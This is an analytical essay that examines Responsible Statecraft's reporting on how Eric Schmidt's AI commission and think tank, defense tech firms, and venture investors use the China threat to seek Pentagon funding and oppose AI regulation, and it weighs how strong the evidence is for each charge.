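# Responsible Statecraft on how technology and defense firms use the China AI threat in Washington

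## The magazine, Eric Schmidt's commission and the China argument up to 2023

Responsible Statecraft is the online magazine of the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to rely less on military power and more on diplomacy. This position is called restraint in American foreign policy debates, and the institute contrasts it with "domination". The institute offers its help to members of Congress in both parties. Its founding donors in 2019 also came from two political camps and included George Soros's Open Society Foundations and the Charles Koch Foundation. The magazine's editors promise in its *Donations* notice to acknowledge every gift of $5,000 or more on the website. Kelley Beaucar Vlahos, the editor-in-chief, came from *The American Conservative*, and Eli Clifton, the investigative journalist at large, covers money in politics.

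Since early 2024 the magazine has run a series of reports and opinion pieces on the companies that want to sell AI to the Pentagon. Together, these pieces claim that AI companies, defense tech firms (newer military suppliers built around software and drones, such as Palantir and Anduril), their investors, and organizations led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt invoke China to win Pentagon money and keep regulators away. These groups all use the China argument, which is that the United States must fund, buy or leave unregulated some technology because otherwise China will get ahead.

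Each article is labeled "Reporting", "Analysis" or "Analysis & Opinion", and the label is worth checking before reading. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, which attacks the AI race as an excuse for not regulating, ran as "Analysis & Opinion". It starts the story with Schmidt, but the facts about him were already public. Its original material is an interview with the AI journalist Shakeel Hashim and a timeline of contacts between the tech industry and national security figures. The magazine notes that authors do not necessarily speak for the institute, but it asks outside contributors for pieces that generally reflect its mission, so the opposing case mostly has to come from other sources.

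The dispute involves three separate questions: who profits from the China argument, whether the people who make it overstate the threat, and whether their lobbying changed any decision in Washington. Showing who profits does not answer the other two. A drone maker's orders may explain why its executives talk about China so much, but they are not evidence of how many drones China has. A senator who votes for a bill that a company lobbied for may have wanted the bill anyway. Each question also needs different evidence. Contracts and financial disclosures show who gains, while judging the size of the threat takes military and technical assessment. Showing that lobbying worked requires comparing what officials intended before the lobbyists came with what they did afterwards. The magazine partly concedes that profit is not the only motive, since its article describes the wish for profit and the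 wish to keep American military superiority over China as "often intertwined".

### The commission and its final report

The article opens with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), the federal advisory body that Schmidt chaired. Congress created it in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The *Preface* to NSCAI's final report says the law told the commission to consider national competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage and ways to foster investment, along with the risks of military use and ethical concerns. Competition was therefore part of the commission's mandate from the start, and Schmidt did not need to add it.

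Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 members. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. Four of the others held senior jobs at companies that sell cloud computing, the rented computing power on which most AI runs: Safra Catz at Oracle, Andrew Jassy at Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google. In Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021), John Davisson, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, accepted that private industry deserved a voice. But he said the commission needed more people from human rights groups and civil society because its advice went well beyond weapons buying, into rules on AI use "that will affect everyone".

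In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, published on March 1, 2021, the commissioners wrote that American technological predominance was under threat "for the first time since World War II" and that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to take the lead in AI within a decade if trends did not change. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and wrote that the United States "must win" this competition. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported the commission's finding that the United States still had a "dwindling edge", which would take White House leadership and a lot of money to keep. The commission's forecast runs to about 2031, so it is too early to judge.

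The commissioners wanted non-defense spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion a year by 2026. Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for research a "modest down payment", suggested perhaps $35 billion more for chip factories, and foresaw "hundreds of billions in federal spending" in the coming years. Some of this would plainly help the companies represented on the commission, since the plan included a national research infrastructure with cloud computing, and universities that got public money for computing would still have to rent the machines from somebody. But Schmidt and Work presented shared computing as a way to let others take part, because they worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs.

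The commissioners did not want a complete break with China either. Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that they wrote the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research" or cutting off all technology trade.

One of the three quotations the magazine uses is a forecast that China will probably take over America's "leadership position in AI" within ten years unless the United States acts. This is accurate in substance, since the executive summary has a slightly softer version of the same forecast. But the magazine presents the forecast as a declaration that the country is "actively in an AI arms race", a phrase that appears neither in the executive summary nor in the letter from Schmidt and Work. They wrote of a competition that covers talent, chips, patents and research as well as weapons. Still, the same summary has a 2025 deadline for military AI readiness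 and a goal of staying two generations ahead of China in chips, and a reader could reasonably call that an arms race.

The other two quotations are about speed. In one, the commission says the government "still operates at human speed, not machine speed". In the other, it says delay will push all of the risk onto a later generation of Americans, who may have to fight a modern enemy with old tools. The magazine copied both sentences accurately from a single page of the January 2021 draft of NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021), but left out the text just above them. There the commissioners asked for "quick, but careful and responsible AI adoption" and borrowed a rule from the basketball coach John Wooden: "be quick, but don't hurry." They called some current AI systems "narrow and brittle", wanted rigorous testing and safeguards for all current systems, and warned that badly designed autonomous weapons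 could make a conflict escalate. The line about human speed opens a complaint about slow purchasing, weak data practices and a shortage of skilled staff, not about safety checks.

So when the magazine concludes that, from this perspective, "the risk posed by AI is failing to be first", it leaves out half of the page. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* has a similar emphasis, though. It presents the need for the government to field AI quickly as the main message of the more than 700 pages.

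The safeguards were more than decoration. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the chapter on weapons, the commissioners recommended that the United States

- state publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same pledge from Russia and China;
- open regular talks with China on how AI could destabilize a crisis;
- agree with allies on standards for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons;
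- look for technical ways to verify future arms control agreements on AI weapons, and to stop such weapons from spreading.

The commissioners also rejected a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports their argument that a treaty would deny these weapons to the United States and its allies, while Russian or Chinese promises "likely would be empty ones". This is hard to reconcile with their nuclear proposal, because they admitted that nobody could verify a nuclear pledge either, yet argued that it "could still be stabilizing". One defense is that each side gives up little by keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches and avoids a potential disaster, whereas giving up a useful weapon is a large sacrifice and tempts everyone to cheat. That defense is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about what China wants,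 and the commissioners wrote that it was unclear whether Russia and China shared American concerns.

The magazine could have made more of a different gap in the commission's safeguards, nearly all of which apply to government agencies that use AI. The commissioners judged that existing Pentagon procedures could produce safe and lawful autonomous weapons, and their executive summary proposes no safety rules for the AI that companies build and sell commercially. A critic who wants the industry regulated could fairly object to that omission without claiming that the commission ignored risk.

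The commissioners reported that Congress had written a number of their recommendations into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 before the final report was out. This is better evidence of an effect on decisions than most lobbying stories offer, but it is not quite evidence of lobbying, because Congress had asked for the advice. *The Nation* was an early critic. Its article *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* said the report received close and admiring attention in high government circles because it supported what senior policy-makers of both parties already believed about China. If they already believed this, the commission did not have to change their minds and instead gave them a plan and what it would cost.

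### The commission's private successor

In October 2021 Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to strengthen "America's long-term competitiveness" as AI and other technologies reshape security, the economy and society, according to a witness biography published for a House hearing (U.S. Congress, 2023). The name refers to the Rockefeller Special Studies Project of the Cold War. Ylli Bajraktari, who moved to SCSP after serving as the NSCAI's executive director, said Schmidt and Henry Kissinger liked the older project for its "focus on a competitor". At least a dozen NSCAI staff members moved to SCSP, according to *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, published in April 2024 by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project. SCSP operates as a program of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a nonprofit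 that Schmidt and his wife control. Since 2024 SCSP has also run the AI Expo, a trade show in Washington.

SCSP kept the NSCAI's people and subject but not its public obligations. As a federal advisory committee, the NSCAI held five public plenary sessions, posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment and answered more than two dozen requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. SCSP is a program inside a private foundation, so the act does not apply to it, and no one in Congress nominates its members. For this reason, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called SCSP a "privatized version" of the commission.

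EPIC also reported that an SCSP blog post attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". This is a hostile summary of a single post and would be weak evidence alone, but Schmidt's own remarks are clearer. In a December 2021 interview quoted by the Tech Transparency Project, he proposed to "wait until something bad happens" before working out how to regulate AI, arguing that rules would slow everybody down and that China was not stopping for them. In 2023, when some executives and researchers proposed a six-month pause on new generative AI models, he objected that it would "simply benefit China".

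Responsible Statecraft accuses SCSP and its allies of promoting the message that America must build AI first and worry about the consequences later. Schmidt said almost exactly that in the December 2021 interview, but the magazine quoted the commission's report, which supports the charge poorly. The two differ partly because Schmidt spoke for himself in the interview, whereas 15 people negotiated the report he signed as chairman.

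SCSP's later *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* sets out a plan for a "commanding lead" over China's military and treats AI and digital warfare as areas to "seize and hold". Schmidt himself has sounded more cautious. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, arguing against a government AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. They wrote that China would see such a program coming and might sabotage it or escalate. That argument is hard to reconcile with the view that Schmidt will say anything about China to increase federal spending. It is also hard to reconcile with the memorandum, unless one thinks a country can seek a commanding lead in military AI without alarming its rival.

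### Schmidt's investments

Before Responsible Statecraft did, CNBC charged that Schmidt had a financial interest in his own advice, in an October 24, 2022 report that Newsio reposted. Using the investment database Crunchbase, CNBC found that Schmidt had made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission, including one in Beacon, whose software helps shippers manage freight. A week later, the news site Protocol ran a piece with a headline about his "push to profit from an AI cold war with China".

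In its own report, CNBC said it had found no indication that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule or law. It also pointed out that the commission was designed as an outside advisory group of industry participants. Executives from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft sat on it openly. Advisers who understand the AI business will also have a financial interest in it.

This is a good answer to an accusation of law-breaking, but most of the critics were complaining about how little the public could see. When Schmidt joined the commission, he filed a 38-page financial conflict-of-interest disclosure, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners. The government withheld every page when EPIC's side of the argument came to rely on public records. The ethics officials who received the form could therefore weigh his holdings, but a member of Congress reading his call for tens of billions in AI spending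 could not. Beacon, a freight software company, is a weak example of a conflict because its link to federal AI spending is remote, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was typical of his holdings without the 38 pages.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin on December 13, 2022, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) cited the CNBC and Protocol articles. According to Senator Warren's office (2022), she wrote that Schmidt's investments and the lack of disclosure "create the appearance" that advisory boards were a tool for "influence-peddling and profiteering". She covered both the NSCAI and the Defense Innovation Board, another Pentagon advisory body that Schmidt had chaired. Her office added that, according to press reports, several companies Schmidt had invested in had won multimillion-dollar Defense Department contracts.

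The letter adds a senator's support more than new facts, and her office was careless with the commission's work. Its press release dates the commission's report to late 2021, but the report came out in March of that year. The release also cites the $32 billion spending target in a complaint about Defense Department conflicts, although the commissioners proposed that sum for non-defense research. Neither error concerns the contracts. But proving that Schmidt profited from his advice would require matching a recommendation to a program and that program to one of his companies, which takes more evidence than showing an appearance of conflict.

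The Tech Transparency Project examined Schmidt's investments in China. Tax filings show that in 2019, while he chaired the commission, the Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder Ltd., which pools investors' money and passes it to a larger fund run by the Chinese private equity firm Hillhouse Capital. The larger fund's holdings include Alibaba and Baidu. Hillhouse had also set up a $150 million AI fund with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2021, the commission's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" when describing what the West was up against. The most recent tax filing available in April 2024 still showed a stake in Gaoling worth over $16 million.

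The group also obtained emails from September 2019 in which a staff member at Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's private philanthropic venture, asked the NSCAI's staff to suggest people Schmidt could meet about AI "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China that November. A research director at the commission was "happy to help out". Schmidt was a special government employee at the time, and the rules bar such employees from using official staff time for private purposes. The emails do not show what the commission's staff recommended, and the Tech Transparency Project wrote only that the help "could run afoul" of the rules. SCSP declined to comment.

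Unlike the start-up investments, the $17 million does not give Schmidt a way to profit from the China argument. An investor in Chinese AI companies stands to lose if Washington acts on warnings about them, and the money belongs to a nonprofit, so gains stay with the foundation and do not go to him personally. But the finding does make him look inconsistent. On the same November trip he told Fu Ying, a former Chinese deputy foreign minister, that the United States should treat China as a competitor and not as an enemy, according to a summary from Tsinghua University. Two weeks earlier he and Work had warned Congress that strategic competitors would use AI to threaten Americans. A generous reader can reconcile these positions, because one can fear a rival and still trade with it, and the commission advised much the same. The Tech Transparency Project also suggested that Chinese AI companies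 "may be indirectly funding" SCSP through returns on the stake, but it inferred this from the foundation's accounts, and nobody has traced such a payment.

White Stork is the business that comes closest to fitting the magazine's charge. Responsible Statecraft dates it to August 2023 and describes it as a military start-up that develops AI attack drones for Ukraine to use against Russia. By then Schmidt had been funding SCSP, which advised on how the Pentagon should adopt AI weapons, for almost two years, and he had now begun to make such weapons himself. He could not have had a conflict of interest over White Stork as NSCAI chairman, because the commission finished its work before the company existed. The company's first customer, Ukraine, was fighting Russia, not preparing for a war with China. The magazine mentions White Stork in one sentence, to illustrate how far private industry drives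 military AI, and reports no Pentagon contract for it.

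## 2024: reports on investors and defense tech firms seeking Pentagon money

Schmidt backed military start-ups well before White Stork. In 2019 his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, helped Rebellion Defense, a maker of military AI software, raise $63 million. *Do venture capitalists want forever war?*, an opinion piece published by Responsible Statecraft in December 2023, includes Rebellion among its rising companies. In January 2024 the magazine published another opinion piece, by Shana Marshall, who studies the arms trade at George Washington University. The two pieces give the magazine's basic explanation of why investors might want officials in Washington to feel threatened.

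### Why investors gain from a sense of threat

Venture capital is investment in young companies, most of which fail, in the hope of very large returns from a few. The argument in the December piece has four steps:

1. About 75% of the start-ups that venture capitalists fund fail, so the survivors have to earn enough to cover the losses.
2. Returns of that size are uncommon in defense, where companies depend on government contracts.
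3. Such returns become more likely in times of tension and conflict, when governments want more weapons.
4. Investors in military start-ups therefore gain when officials feel threatened, and have a reason to encourage the feeling.

The piece has no figures on returns to support the second and third steps, though both are plausible. It quotes the investors to support the fourth. A representative of America's Frontier Fund, a venture capital firm, said a "kinetic event in the Pacific", meaning a war over Taiwan, would make some of its investments go up "10x, like overnight". Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said he gets further with lawmakers when he mentions China. He comes close to describing the China argument as a sales technique, although he was talking about American AI and technology companies in general, not weapons.

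The piece concludes that the investors are "looking for a fight", which goes further than the four steps do. Investors can profit from fear without any fighting, because the Pentagon pays for drones whether it buys them to deter an invasion of Taiwan or to fight a war. Another quotation suggests the opposite of the piece's conclusion. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, said many venture capitalists are hawkish because losing Taiwan would be "an actual existential threat" to their investments there. Those investors have a selfish reason to want a stronger military, but they would lose money in a war.

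Marshall's Responsible Statecraft article, *How VC is busting the Military Industrial Complex*, also argues that venture capitalists need the Pentagon to buy differently because they want to leave within a few years. They invest a limited sum, build a company up until it can sell shares to the public, and cash out. The primes, the five long-established contractors that take the largest share of Pentagon contracts, instead have permanent factories, huge workforces and programs that last for decades. Marshall's two examples of what the investors offer the Pentagon are weapons by subscription and "attritable" drones, which are cheap enough to lose and replace in large numbers.

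Marshall wrote that investors promote these ideas because they suit the business model and "not because these fit some strategic framework". This is the weakest part of her case, because some investors have given strategic reasons. A longer version, *The Military Industrial Venture Capital Complex* (Marshall, 2023), reported that two partners at Andreessen Horowitz had justified cheap, replaceable weapons by pointing to the war in Ukraine and the long supply lines of the Pacific. These reasons may be bad, and the partners would profit if the Pentagon accepted them, but Marshall does not examine whether they are right.

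Marshall cites the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 as a case in which appeals to national security brought in money. Investors with large deposits there told the Pentagon that a collapse would hurt defense start-ups, and the Treasury stepped in on March 12. Marshall first dated the lobbying to 2022, and the magazine later corrected the timing. The Treasury also had an ordinary bank run to worry about, so the sequence of events does not show that the security argument persuaded it.

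### The Office of Strategic Capital

By early 2024, investors had put a lot of money into military technology companies, but those companies had sold rather little. *VC/DC*, a March 2024 opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, cited a New York Times estimate that venture capital spending on the sector rose from about $6.7 billion in 2016 to $34 billion in 2022. Palantir estimated that the top 100 venture-funded military start-ups had only $2 billion to $5 billion in government contracts.

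The Pentagon usually funds companies by buying their products or giving them research grants. Its Office of Strategic Capital, set up in December 2022, can also lend to them and guarantee their loans. A loan lets a company build a factory before it has enough orders to pay for one, and a guarantee commits the government to repay a private lender if the company cannot. The office's director, Jason Rathje, announced on March 8, 2024, at a festival in Austin, that it had received this authority, a first within the Pentagon. Responsible Statecraft traces the office to concern over China's investment in next-generation technology. The office's strategy lists 14 "critical technologies" eligible for support, including hypersonics, quantum computing, autonomous systems and AI.

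Borrowers must match the loan with private money. This protects taxpayers to some extent, since private investors share the risk, but it also steers public loans toward companies that venture capitalists have already chosen. The magazine emphasizes the second effect and calls the office Silicon Valley's "biggest step toward molding the Pentagon in its own image". That seems too strong, because a company with a loan but no customer still fails. Steve Blank, who teaches at Stanford, says in the piece that the start-ups have "a demand problem, not a funding problem." The piece also reports that in 2023 Palantir spent over $5 million on lobbying, Anduril over $1.5 million and Shield AI, which makes autonomous drones, over $1 million.

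The Pentagon has since sought much more money for the office. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), the office had $1.5 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon asked for nearly $20.2 billion for 2027. All but $216 million of the 2027 request would have to come through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority.

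### Replicator and the Quincy brief

Replicator was the Pentagon's first big attempt to buy the kind of weapon Marshall described. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced it to an audience of contractors in August 2023. She wanted thousands of cheap autonomous systems within about 18 months, and she named China as the reason: "We'll counter the PLA's mass with mass of our own". (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's military.)

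In June 2024 Michael Brenes and William Hartung examined the program in the Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*, a policy brief with far more evidence than the magazine's opinion pieces. They argued from history that new weapons rarely change war as much as their promoters expect. In Vietnam the United States built an "electronic battlefield" of sensors and communications to find enemy fighters, who responded with decoys such as fake bridges. After the 1991 Gulf War the Pentagon and contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target, but government auditors found that each destroyed target took an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions.

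Brenes and Hartung's account of Ukraine has held up less well. They wrote that Ukraine relied on missiles, artillery and armored vehicles and that advanced technology was not what it needed most. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described tens of thousands of drones on the front lines. He said drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars had sunk or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions. But he also said that people still controlled most of the drones remotely and that the drones did not cooperate as a swarm. By then, cheap drones had proved effective, but the autonomous swarms that Replicator's supporters wanted had not.

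The brief also reports that American start-ups' drones were "expensive, glitchy and hard to repair", and that Ukrainians turned to more reliable Chinese ones. Brenes and Hartung used this against the start-ups. A supporter of the China argument could also use it, since it suggests that China was ahead in an important weapon.

The 2024 reports showed that the amount of venture capital going into military technology is uncertain. Estimates ranged from $6 billion a year (the *Wall Street Journal*) to $33 billion in 2022 alone (the *Financial Times*), and the *New York Times* gave a total of $125 billion over four years. The reports also followed up on Rebellion Defense. The magazine had written in December 2023 that Rebellion's contracts had doubled that year and that it had won Air Force contracts "worth up to $950 million" in 2020. That figure is a ceiling, and the Pentagon need not spend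 it all. According to the brief, Rebellion hired lobbyists and former Pentagon staff and reached a valuation of $1 billion, but its chief executive resigned after it failed in 2023 to win a contract on which he had staked the company's future.

Rebellion fits the magazine's argument poorly. Schmidt, who had chaired a Pentagon advisory board, backed the company, yet the Pentagon did not buy its product. Brenes and Hartung acknowledged that the losses fell on investors, not taxpayers. They replied that the government might feel obliged to rescue a start-up that had already won large contracts, which is possible but had not happened to Rebellion. They proposed modest remedies. They wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave lawmakers nonpartisan technical advice until 1995. They also wanted it to make start-ups disclose their investors and to tighten the rules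 on officials who leave for the industry. Under current law, retired officers who join venture capital firms do not count as lobbyists.

Hicks had said that Replicator would mostly use money already in the budget. Brenes and Hartung expected the military services, the prime contractors and Congress to defend their existing programs, so the Pentagon would "almost certainly" ask for a larger budget to pay for both those programs and Replicator. The Pentagon has since moved Replicator to Special Operations Command and renamed it the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Breaking Defense reported that the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon wanted $54.6 billion for it in 2027, with only $1 billion in the regular budget. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request gathers "all unmanned efforts" in one place, so not all of the increase is new activity.

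The forecast looks accurate so far. The Pentagon asked for extra money first and treated cuts to older weapons as the fallback. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, raised the possibility of sacrificing some "exquisite weapons" for cheap autonomous ones if reconciliation failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

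### Two conferences in Washington

The magazine also sent people to hear the industry talk. In May 2024 Connor Echols attended the Hill and Valley Forum, a yearly meeting of technology executives, investors and politicians, and Responsible Statecraft published his report. He named his speakers and quoted them:

- Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, said that investors and officials were "coming together around some obvious truths".
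- Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems, said that adversaries were moving "super quickly" and "we have to act really quickly".
- Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that "if America and American companies lose, that means China wins".
- Senator Lindsey Graham warned that Chinese cars could be "roving spy labs".
- Senator Todd Young argued that Americans would have to accept AI drones that make "life and death decisions", because their enemies would use them.

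Johnson's sentence is the purest version of the China argument in the report, since it equates the success of American companies with the country's. But it came from a politician. Echols showed that executives and senior lawmakers said very similar things on the same stage, which fits his account of a growing alliance but doesn't show whether the executives persuaded the lawmakers or invited those who already agreed. Echols based his conclusion that Congress was "more than happy" to help free AI from oversight on four hours of speeches, not on votes.

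Echols also reported a more concrete conflict of interest involving the forum's organizer, Jacob Helberg. Helberg advised Palantir while he sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on China. Critics said he stood to gain from worse relations between the two countries, which he strenuously denied. He had a conflict because he held a stake in a military supplier while helping to tell lawmakers how dangerous China was. Neither Echols nor the December piece identifies any advice from Helberg that brought Palantir business. Echols credits him with the success of the campaign to ban TikTok, which has no obvious connection to Palantir's sales.

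The second article, Responsible Statecraft's *20 unhinged comments heard at an AI conference in DC*, appeared in June 2024. It covers that year's AI Expo, the trade show run by Schmidt's SCSP. It lists twenty remarks, which the author calls "some of the craziest things I remember hearing", and adds a satirical "translation" to each. The article needs more care than the first because it names none of the speakers, so nobody can check the wording or tell how senior a speaker was.

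Some of the remarks support the financial argument. One speaker said that venture capitalists pick very hard technologies "because they only want the big wins". Another said that private funding will stop if investors keep losing money on defense technology. A third wanted the government to fund industries such as semiconductors, which need too much capital and time for venture capital. The accusation of bad faith is the author's own. The author translates the remark about big wins to mean that investors know the products will never work and plan to sell out before anyone notices, but no speaker says this in the twenty quotations.

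The article's introduction describes a crowd obsessed with "the cusp of the Chinese century", but only one of the twenty remarks it lists mentions China: "China isn't this compartmentalized." The list is decent anecdotal evidence that companies wanted easier access to public money, but poor evidence of how they used China to get it.

### The firms' case against the primes

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, published the fullest statement of the other side in October 2024. *The Defense Reformation* is a set of 18 theses in imitation of Martin Luther, and Sankar attached it to his Senate statement three months later (Sankar (2025), in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*). His main complaint is that the Pentagon is a monopsony, a market's only buyer, and buys badly. Cost-plus contracts cover a company's costs and add a profit, so a company that works faster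 and cheaper earns less. Sankar would keep them for perhaps 5% of purchases, such as aircraft carriers. For the rest, he wants companies to risk their own money and several military programs to compete on the same problem.

Sankar's best example is SpaceX, which he credits with cutting launch costs by 85%. NASA had estimated that the company's rocket would cost $4 billion to develop, and by his account SpaceX did it for $400 million. He also blames the mergers that followed a 1993 Pentagon dinner, where officials told contractors to expect deep cuts. The number of prime contractors has since fallen from 51 to five, and the share of major weapons spending that goes to companies that do little besides defense has risen from 6% to 86%. He thinks this cut the military off from commercial innovation.

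Sankar makes his case urgent by pointing to China, which he calls a "peer adversary" that now excels at mass production as America did in World War II. He says the United States is in "an undeclared state of emergency". But his point about incentives would be just as sound if China were friendly, so showing that he exaggerates the threat would not refute most of the theses.

Sankar is also an interested party. Palantir calls itself the first software prime contractor, according to Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change* (2024), and in one of the theses he proposes that the government stop building software that companies already sell. Still, his critics agree with much of his diagnosis. Brenes and Hartung found no evidence that the mergers of the 1990s saved money, and they pointed out that the F-35 fighter took 23 years to go from conception to approval for full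 production. But Sankar, who writes that "the only requirement is winning," wants far less process, while Brenes and Hartung fear that companies with little oversight will overcharge for weapons that do not work.

Luckey told CNBC that the United States could be better defended on perhaps half of its $1 trillion defense budget if it stopped buying the "wrong things", according to *Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026). He explained why in a May 2026 interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), saying that Anduril designs products with its own money and then sells them, so it earns more when it makes them more cheaply. He said that Anduril spent $900 million on Fury, an autonomous fighter jet, beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for the contract, and flew the jet 556 days after signing. He also said that Anduril charges a tenth of what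 competitors do for its most mature products and keeps a 40% profit margin on them.

Fury is a real achievement, but its fast first flight doesn't prove that it will make the air force cheaper, and the prices and margins are Luckey's own figures. Janet Abou-Elias and Hartung respond that the savings remain unproven. One drone costs less than an F-35, but a war might use up many of them, and the software could fail at a crucial moment. They would welcome an end to the primes' dominance if independent tests showed that the new weapons worked. They worry more that leaders who expect few American casualties will go to war more readily, and that cheaper weapons would make this problem worse.

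Luckey's promise complicates the charge that defense tech firms just want a bigger budget, but Anduril could do very well under a smaller one. The primes receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract spending, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, and Anduril could grow for years by taking part of that share. Investors are counting on that growth. Luckey's interviewer put Anduril's value at around $60 billion, on projected revenue of $4.3 billion for the year.

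In the same interview, Luckey accepted the logic of the magazine's argument. He said private companies should not develop defenses against biological weapons without supervision, because a company with a cure to sell would profit if the government saw how bad an outbreak could be. He added that "someone is gonna follow the incentive," but did not apply the point to companies that sell drones.

### AI's share of the Pentagon budget

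Scharre rejects the idea that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. Scholars use the term for above-normal military spending driven by competition between two countries. "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority," he said, citing a Bloomberg count, then a couple of years old, that put AI at about 1% of the Pentagon's budget.

Executives who say the country is racing China and critics who say the Pentagon is dominated by AI companies both have to explain why the 1% figure is so low. The figure is also rough, since the Pentagon itself does not know how much it spends on AI.

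The 2027 request might change the answer. The $54.6 billion for the drone group is about 3.6% of the $1.5 trillion that the Pentagon wants, but Congress has not approved the request, and much of the group's money would go to aircraft, boats and maintenance rather than AI. The total may matter more under Scharre's definition. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the whole request 42% above the current year's budget, certainly above normal. It is less clear whether competition with China drives the increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China, and discusses low munitions stocks at length.

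Scharre thinks the competition is real. He fears that militaries could push each other into giving machines control because machines decide faster. Young told the forum something similar, but Scharre expects this to take decades and regards it as a danger to manage. He calls the present contest an "adoption competition". American AI companies may be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but he thinks the US military is at least five years behind the best commercial AI, so the companies' lead makes almost no difference to it. If he is right, Sankar has a point about how the Pentagon buys technology, and keeping American AI companies ahead of Chinese ones matters much less for military strength than supporters of that goal suggest.

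## The China argument against AI regulation, from late 2024 to 2026

Military suppliers use the China argument mainly to ask for money, while AI companies that sell mostly to businesses and the public use it to oppose regulation. Responsible Statecraft's main article on the argument against regulation is *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, published in the second half of 2024.

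The author notes that companies make most AI breakthroughs, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. Companies in a race gain by being first, so they give too little weight to warnings about particular projects. They also tell politicians that rules would let China win. The longer this works, the harder it becomes to pass rules, because more businesses come to profit from having few of them.

To show that racing reduces caution, the author cites Jan Leike, who resigned as head of a safety team at OpenAI and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is good evidence of commercial pressure but weak evidence about competition with China, since Leike's complaint would make sense even if China had no AI industry. The author gives no similar case from military AI, which is secret, and writes only that such cases are "not hard to imagine".

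The article's point about delay comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology*, but the article gives only half of his argument. Collingridge's dilemma is that a new technology is easy to control before anyone knows what harm it will do, and hard to control once the harm is plain, because by then the economy depends on it. The article concludes that the only solution is "bold action now". But acting early doesn't solve the dilemma, because it avoids the risk of writing no rules by accepting the risk of writing the wrong ones.

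### Does the argument work on politicians?

The author blames race rhetoric for a "near total block" on meaningful federal legislation and cites Steve Scalise, the House Republican majority leader. By the author's paraphrase, Scalise said Republicans would support no meaningful AI regulation, so as to uphold American technological dominance. His opposition matters a great deal because a majority leader can keep bills off the House floor. It is less clear that rhetoric about China caused the block, since many Republicans dislike new business regulation anyway and the Democrats who then ran the Senate passed no general AI law either.

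Andreessen's remark about mentioning China to lawmakers supports the author's argument more directly, because he says that doing so sways people who had favored regulating AI. But an investor has some reason to exaggerate how persuasive he is, and the author names no official who dropped a bill or changed a vote afterwards.

Hashim reasons in his interview with the author that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works". That is a fair guess, but lobbyists also repeat arguments that fail, and their clients pay them either way. His examples are the Hill and Valley Forum and the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Facebook founded. A *New York Times* report carried by the Las Vegas Sun supports the first example, as it found that executives planned to use the forum's 2024 meeting to lobby directly against AI regulation.

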